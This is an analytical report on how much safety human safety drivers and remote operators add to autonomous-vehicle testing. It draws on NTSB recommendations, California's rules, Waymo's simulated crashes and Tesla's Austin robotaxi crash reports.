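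California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has since rewritten the state's rules, adopting the new version on April 28, 2026. The DMV called it the most comprehensive in the country (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). According to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the rules set stricter requirements for permits, incident and other reporting, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. They also allow autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds for the first time.

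Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that manufacturers must begin testing with a safety driver before moving to driverless operation. These drivers will supervise prototype heavy trucks, which need more room to stop than an SUV. Some of the new provisions took effect immediately, and the California DMV is phasing in the rest.

### The NTSB's six recommendations

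The NTSB made six recommendations after the Tempe crash.

| Number | Recipient | Request |
|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require developers to submit a safety self-assessment before or during road tests |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate these reports continually, including how developers monitor their drivers |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and driver inattention |
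| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts review each application before the state grants a permit |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to do what the NTSB asked of Arizona |
| H-19-52 | Uber | Finish setting up a safety management system |

NHTSA declined for the time being to adopt the two recommendations addressed to it. In a letter of March 6, 2020, it said it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information from a safety perspective (NHTSA, 2020). It considered voluntary disclosure the best and quickest route to transparency and safety, and promised to reconsider when there was more agreement.

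NHTSA nevertheless asked the NTSB to classify both recommendations as "Open-Acceptable", a status for unfinished recommendations with a satisfactory response. In a similar case earlier, the NTSB had asked NHTSA to verify that driver assistance systems work only in the conditions they were designed for, and had classified the agency's refusal as "Open—Unacceptable Response". The NTSB's web page on the Tempe case lists all six recommendations without giving their status.

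Arizona had not changed its testing requirements by the time the NTSB adopted its report, 20 months after the crash, so other companies could still test there just as Uber had. Uber was the most cooperative recipient of the NTSB's recommendations. It had already hired people with experience in safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks, and it expected to complete its own system by 2024.

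### Mandatory review or voluntary reporting

NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt (2019), in *Highly Automated Vehicles*, told a US Senate committee that he was still concerned about the safety culture of the many other companies running similar tests. He argued that test vehicles fit badly into the US system, in which NHTSA regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. When a person supervises software, it may be unclear which of them is in control, and NHTSA and the states can each leave the problem to the other.

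The voluntary system had also produced few self-assessments. By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted one to NHTSA, while California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with a driver. The reports varied widely in detail, and NHTSA did not evaluate them. Uber submitted its report in November 2018, more than seven months after one of its cars killed someone.

NHTSA's point about the lack of consensus has some merit, because a badly chosen measure can make testing more dangerous. California required companies to report how often their systems disengaged. In a 2019 paper cited by the NTSB, Koopman and Osyk criticised this rule because a company could lower its count by letting the system keep driving when it should hand over control. Voluntary schemes can also attract wide participation. All six developers testing in Pennsylvania in 2019 had applied for the state's optional permit, which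 served as a stamp of approval.

Companies have also made some progress voluntarily. AVSC announced in 2021 that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, had audited the test-driver procedures of the developer Argo AI. Uber and Waymo joined AVSC in 2023.

It still makes sense for regulators to review how a company supervises its drivers, even without agreement on how to score a car's perception of pedestrians. They can ask how many people are in the car, how long they drive and how often someone checks the video without measuring the software's performance. Pennsylvania's experience suggests these questions are useful, since officials there needed more information or clarification from all six applicants before granting a permit. This doesn't show that the permits prevented crashes, and the NTSB found no comprehensive study of whether state rules make testing safer.

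On balance, mandatory review of staffing and supervision is better than voluntary review, provided that reviewers look beyond the written plan. Before the crash, Uber could truthfully have described three weeks of training, a phone ban, cameras in every car and a drug-testing policy. A reviewer who asked for records would have learned that Uber could not say how often anyone checked the video, and that it had never given Vasquez a drug test.

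## How much safety a safety driver adds

The number of crashes a safety driver prevents depends on how often the car would crash without the driver's help and how often the driver fails to intervene successfully. Developers rarely publish either figure, so outsiders have to rely on a simple model, Waymo's simulations, and crash reports, which leave out every crash that a driver prevented.

### When a better car is riskier to test

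Gerling Konrad and colleagues' calculation of uncorrected failures also works as a model of crashes. If a car meets *f* situations per mile in which it would crash without help, and its safety driver misses a share *m* of them, then:

crashes per mile = *f* × *m*

A hypothetical early prototype needs its driver to intervene every 100 miles. The driver stays alert and misses only 0.1 percent of these situations, so the car crashes once every 100,000 miles. A later version needs intervention only every 10,000 miles, but its driver has got used to smooth trips and misses 20 percent. That car crashes once every 50,000 miles, twice as often as the prototype, even though it needs intervention 100 times less often.

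The table adds two more hypothetical stages of development and gives the results for 100,000 miles of testing.

| Miles between situations | Situations | Share missed | Crashes | Crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 999 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1% | 1 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20% | 2 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A better version of the software is riskier to test only if the driver's miss rate grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. Going from one failure every 100 miles to one every 10,000 makes failures 100 times rarer, so the two versions would be equally risky to test if the later version's driver missed 10 percent of them. At a lower miss rate, the later version would be less risky.

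The risk cannot keep growing, because a driver can at worst miss every situation that needs a rescue. A car that needs a rescue once in 100,000 miles will crash at most that often, even if its driver is asleep, so testing it is no riskier than testing the earliest prototype in the table. Testing is most dangerous in the middle of development, when failures are rare enough for drivers to relax but still common enough to hurt people.

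Real miss rates may not rise this steeply. A miss rate of 20 percent is believable for someone who has come to trust the car, since 28 percent of the drivers in two of Volvo's track experiments hit the obstacle. The 0.1 percent figure for the early driver has much less support. If that driver missed 1 percent instead, the early prototype would crash every 10,000 miles, and the later version would be five times safer to test. The paradox therefore depends on the early driver's miss rate as much as on the later driver's.

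### Koopman and Osyk's safety case

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the car and its supervisor as a single system, whose failures include the same product of two rates. Because human performance changes with the failure rate, they argue, a developer cannot simply assume that having a person on board makes a test safe. It needs a safety case for the supervision itself, which should show that:

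- the supervisor is alert and can respond to a failure in time;
- the supervisor deals with the failure adequately;
- the car's failures are of a kind and frequency that a person can supervise.

A company could use gaze records as evidence of alertness and drivers' responses to faults on a closed course as evidence of skill. It is easier to overlook the requirement that the car's failures be ones a driver can catch. Even an excellent driver may be unable to supervise a car that fails once a month, without an alert, a second before impact. The developer also has to revisit the safety argument as the software improves, because evidence from drivers who corrected the car every hour is of little use for judging drivers who correct it once a month.

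A company would need its drivers to handle about 3,000 staged failures in a row to be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than 0.1 percent of failures. The staged failures would also have to be as rare as real ones, since frequent tests keep people alert. If they came once every 10,000 miles, the test would take 30 million miles.

Koopman and Osyk outline how to structure the safety argument, but companies still have to supply the numbers. Even if a company can collect them only by testing, it can start on closed courses and at low speeds, where a missed failure does less harm. Pedestrians have not agreed to take part in the tests, so it seems right to require the company to produce the evidence.

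### Waymo's simulated crashes

Waymo made an early attempt to measure what safety drivers prevent. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in the Phoenix area in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. For every disengagement, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the operator had left the automation on.

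The simulation began with the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data at the moment the operator took over, and ran the software version the car was using at the time. Waymo then checked whether the car's simulated path overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else on the road. If it did, Waymo replaced the other person's recorded movement with a model of how people typically brake or swerve to avoid a collision, because that person might have braked if the car had behaved differently. If the two still touched, Waymo counted a simulated contact.

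The paper found 27 disengagements that had prevented a contact. In two other cases, a contact happened even though the operator took over, but it would have been somewhat worse without the takeover, according to the simulation. The cars had 19 actual contacts with operators on board and, based on the paper's counts, would have had 46 without them. The operators therefore prevented about 59 percent of contacts and more than doubled the distance between contacts, from about 133,000 miles to 321,000.

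Most of these contacts were minor, and Waymo expected none of them, real or simulated, to cause severe injuries. Five of the eight most serious were simulated contacts that the operators had prevented or made milder. In one of these simulations, a car came the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night and hit it at 29 mph after it had braked to a stop. In four less serious cases, someone tried to pass the Waymo car on the right while it was slowing for a right turn. The operator took over each time, whereas the simulated car turned into the other vehicle's path. The operators seem to have helped largely by anticipating other people's bad driving.

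Rescues had also become rare. The 27 work out at one every 226,000 miles, so at an average of 30 mph an operator would go about 7,500 hours between them, or nearly four years of full-time work.

Schwall and colleagues expect trained operators to avoid collisions better than ordinary drivers because operators can give their full attention to monitoring. They cite careful selection, training, strict phone rules and drowsiness checks, but give no measurements of attention. It is also impossible to calculate a miss rate from their data. In 14 of the 18 events that they class as actual contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which an operator can do little to prevent.

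The estimate of 27 prevented contacts depends on Waymo's own models of human behaviour. Waymo assumed that the wrong-way driver was too impaired or tired to react, and a different assumption could have eliminated the simulated collision. Other people might have crashed in cases the simulation scored as safe, for example because they were distracted. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They also say that 6.1 million miles is too few to measure the risk of severe crashes, so the study cannot show how many deaths or serious injuries operators prevent.

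Waymo did not rely on this method alone. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, a companion paper from 2020, argues that neither simulation nor actual driving is enough by itself to decide confidently that a car is ready.

### What disengagement counts leave out

Disengagements are much easier to count than to simulate, but the count is a poor measure of how many crashes the driver prevented. In Waymo's study, more than 99.9 percent of disengagements would not have led to contact. Drivers prevented 27 contacts, which implies at least 27,000 disengagements, or an average of at least one every 226 miles. Waymo counted every switch out of automated driving as a disengagement, and only a tiny fraction happened for safety reasons.

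A narrower definition, like California's, excludes many routine switches, but the count still depends on how cautious the drivers are. Suppose one company tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and they do so 50 times in 10,000 miles. Another company with identical cars wants its drivers to wait, and they take over 10 times in the same distance. The second company's software appears five times as good, although its tests may be more dangerous.

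Counts of driver interventions can also mislead within one company, because they fall both when the software improves and when drivers stop noticing its mistakes. A programme whose drivers are becoming complacent could therefore report steady progress until somebody gets hurt. The counts omit the failures drivers miss, so nobody can calculate the miss rate from them.

Disengagements are useful to engineers who examine each one, as Waymo did, and add it to a library of situations for testing future software. But they are a poor basis for ranking companies or deciding when to remove the safety driver.

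### Tesla's monitors in Austin

Tesla's robotaxi service is a more recent and less well-documented case. Its safety monitors at first rode in the passenger seat, and the electric-vehicle news site Electrek (2026) described them as having a finger on a "kill switch". Such a switch can stop the car but cannot steer it. Fortune (2025) reported that NHTSA contacted Tesla the day after the June 2025 launch in Austin because videos appeared to show its cars driving erratically.

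US companies must report crashes to NHTSA if an automated driving system was on at impact or in the 30 seconds before, so they must still report a crash when the safety driver takes over at the last moment. But companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, as two senators complained in a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026).

Tesla at first withheld its descriptions of the crashes as confidential, but in May 2026 it released them for all 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026. Electrek reported that a monitor was on board in every crash. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces the descriptions, which fall into three groups.

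| What happened | Crashes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 | Drivers ran into it from behind at a red light and a stop sign; a bus scraped its side |
| The Tesla made contact while driving itself | 7 | Reversed into a pole at 1 mph; hit a chain at 6 mph; hit a dog at 27 mph |
| A remote operator was driving | 2 | Hit a fence at 8 mph and a construction barricade at 9 mph |

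The Tesla was stationary in six of the eight crashes in which someone else hit it, so the monitor could hardly have helped. A stop control might have prevented some of the seven contacts made while the car was driving itself, such as the one with the pole. These contacts are possible misses by the monitors, but nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes the monitors prevented. Seven misses would make the monitors nearly useless if they had faced ten dangerous situations, but excellent if they had faced 7,000.

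Tesla wrote the descriptions itself, so there is reason for caution about fault. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* found a later report that contradicts itself. Tesla's description says its car stopped behind an SUV, which then reversed into it, but another field lists the Tesla as "Backing". Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, relied on two reports from June 2026, both of which describe the Tesla as stationary. Those descriptions may be right, but the headline's claim about fault has no independent confirmation.

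### Checking the crash rate

In February 2026, several outlets reported that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about four times as often as human drivers. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, traces this to an estimate by Electrek, which divided about 800,000 paid miles by 14 crashes to get one crash every 57,000 miles. The figure for human drivers was Tesla's own estimate that an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles.

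The arithmetic is correct, but the crash count and the mileage may not cover the same driving. Fortune (2026) reported that the fleet had driven about 700,000 paid miles through November, so the 800,000 was an extrapolation to mid-January. If "paid miles" means miles with a customer on board, the total omits the distance the cars drove empty. According to Tesla's descriptions, at least six of the 14 crashes happened without a passenger, and press accounts indicate that the July fence crash did too. Five descriptions clearly mention a passenger, and two are unclear. Counting only those five to seven crashes over the 800,000 paid miles gives one every 114,000 to 160,000 miles, which is much closer to the human figure.

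The figure for human drivers probably leaves out many trivial contacts too. Few drivers would record a pedicab brushing their mirror at a red light, but Tesla had to report it. The evidence is therefore too weak to show that the cars were four times worse than human drivers. It also offers little support for the claim that the cars were safer, since they had a monitor to help and the human drivers did not.

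Electrek argued in March 2026 that the automation must be worse than its crash record because safety monitors were presumably preventing other crashes. The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show how much worse the automation is.

### Crashes under remote control

Two of the first 17 crashes happened under remote control, both with a monitor already in the car. In July 2025, the car would not move forward and its monitor asked for support. A remote operator took control, turned left, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote operator drove into a barricade.

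News outlets disagree about where the monitors sat. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts them behind the wheel in both crashes, while *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* (2026) puts them in the passenger seat. Tesla's descriptions say only that a monitor was present. The seat matters because a monitor behind the wheel could presumably have braked or steered, though the monitors prevented neither collision, wherever they sat.

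By October 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes under remote control. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, citing Electrek, says the later three involved a tree stump in Houston, a parked SUV in Dallas and a dumpster in Austin. All five happened at 9 mph or less. Electrek stresses that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but the reports leave out interventions that ended safely. Tesla does not disclose how often remote operators take over, so the crash rate per intervention is unknown.

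These crashes show that an intervention can cause a crash, a possibility the simple model omits because it assumes that a human either prevents a crash or misses it. A complete account would add crashes caused by interventions to the total. Remote operators may be especially likely to cause them because they see the street only through the car's cameras.

Waymo has avoided this risk. It told Senator Markey in February 2026 that its remote staff advise the car but do not drive it. Electrek reports one exception, a tool that lets trained staff move a stuck car forward at 2 mph, which Waymo says it has used only in training.

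### Taking the monitors out

Tesla tested cars without human monitors in December 2025 and began offering rides in them in January 2026, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. At first, other cars followed some of them, so an empty front seat does not prove that nobody was supervising. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* noted claims that the monitors had moved into these chase cars, but nobody had officially confirmed what the cars were for.

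Tesla removed the monitors gradually. In March, Electrek counted about 35 cars with monitors and one without. By August, the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, according to Bonk (2026), *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. But a monitor was on board a Cybercab that drove into a water-filled pothole that month, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written partly with AI. In September, Tesla put dozens of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or brake pedal, on the city's streets (San Angelo LIVE!'s *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026)).

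Tesla's stated mileage without safety monitors rose quickly. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, gives 380,000 miles in late July and more than one million by September 3. AutoGuide reports that Tesla claimed 3.11 million by mid-October, an increase of about 50,000 miles a day since September 3. Alvarez's August article cites an independent tracker that listed 196 cars operating without monitors. At that fleet size, each car would have had to drive about 250 miles a day. That is possible for a busy taxi, and the fleet was growing, but no federal data exist to check Tesla's figures.

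Tesla also claimed that these miles had produced no injuries. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* summarises a federal report from Dallas in September that is hard to reconcile with this claim. A Tesla carrying two riders drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one rider alleged having sought medical care. The summary does not mention a monitor. Tesla may have excluded the case because an allegation does not prove an injury.

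By late 2026, Tesla had filed 43 robotaxi reports, up from 22 in July. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, again citing Electrek, reports a median speed before the crash of 1 mph. The 21 extra reports over 2.7 million extra miles work out to one crash every 130,000 miles, more than twice the distance Electrek estimated for the period with monitors. This could suggest that the cars became safer once the monitors left.

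### Why the rates cannot be compared

The cars without safety drivers ran newer software, so the apparent improvement could have happened despite the removal of the drivers. Companies usually remove safety drivers when they believe the system has become good enough. Suppose a prototype would crash every 10,000 miles without intervention, and its safety driver fails to prevent 20 percent of those crashes, so it crashes every 50,000 miles. A year later, the company removes the driver from a version that crashes only every 500,000 miles without intervention. The crash rate falls to a tenth, even though the driver had been preventing four out of five crashes.

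AutoGuide reports that four Cybercabs with human test drivers crashed in September 2026, and that two of the crashes caused minor injuries. Three of the four were on highways, which Tesla's driverless robotaxi service avoids. The four reported Cybercab crashes in that service happened at 5 mph or less and injured nobody. Because the routes also differ, the test drivers should not be blamed for the difference in crashes.

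The crash reports and mileage counts also don't cover the same driving. Tesla's count of driverless miles leaves out miles with a monitor, but its 43 crash reports include cars that had one. The extra reports and the extra miles cover slightly different weeks. Crash reports also leave out the times a monitor stopped the car in time.

Better data can solve some of these problems for driverless cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Because robotaxi companies report even trivial contacts, the researchers read the crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22 percent of the crashes involving Level 4 vehicles definitely or possibly met that standard. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had a crash rate 68 percent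 lower than that of human drivers, and they rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often.

The method depends on the researchers' judgement, but any bias may well make Waymo look worse. People often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would report, so the human crash rate is probably too low. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every description will become impractical as fleets grow.

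The results are also limited to the driverless cars in the study. Those cars were seldom the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash, which suggests that a safety driver would have little left to do in them. This does not apply to a prototype that Waymo still considers unready, or to another company's cars.

A fair test of supervision would compare the same software on the same streets in the same months, with and without a safety driver. Early in development, that would mean deliberately exposing the public to an unsupervised prototype. In its 2020 simulations, Waymo avoided this problem by replaying the same miles without the safety driver's intervention. Other developers could do the same if they recorded each takeover. If they also published the results and their mileage, outsiders could estimate how many crashes their safety drivers prevent.
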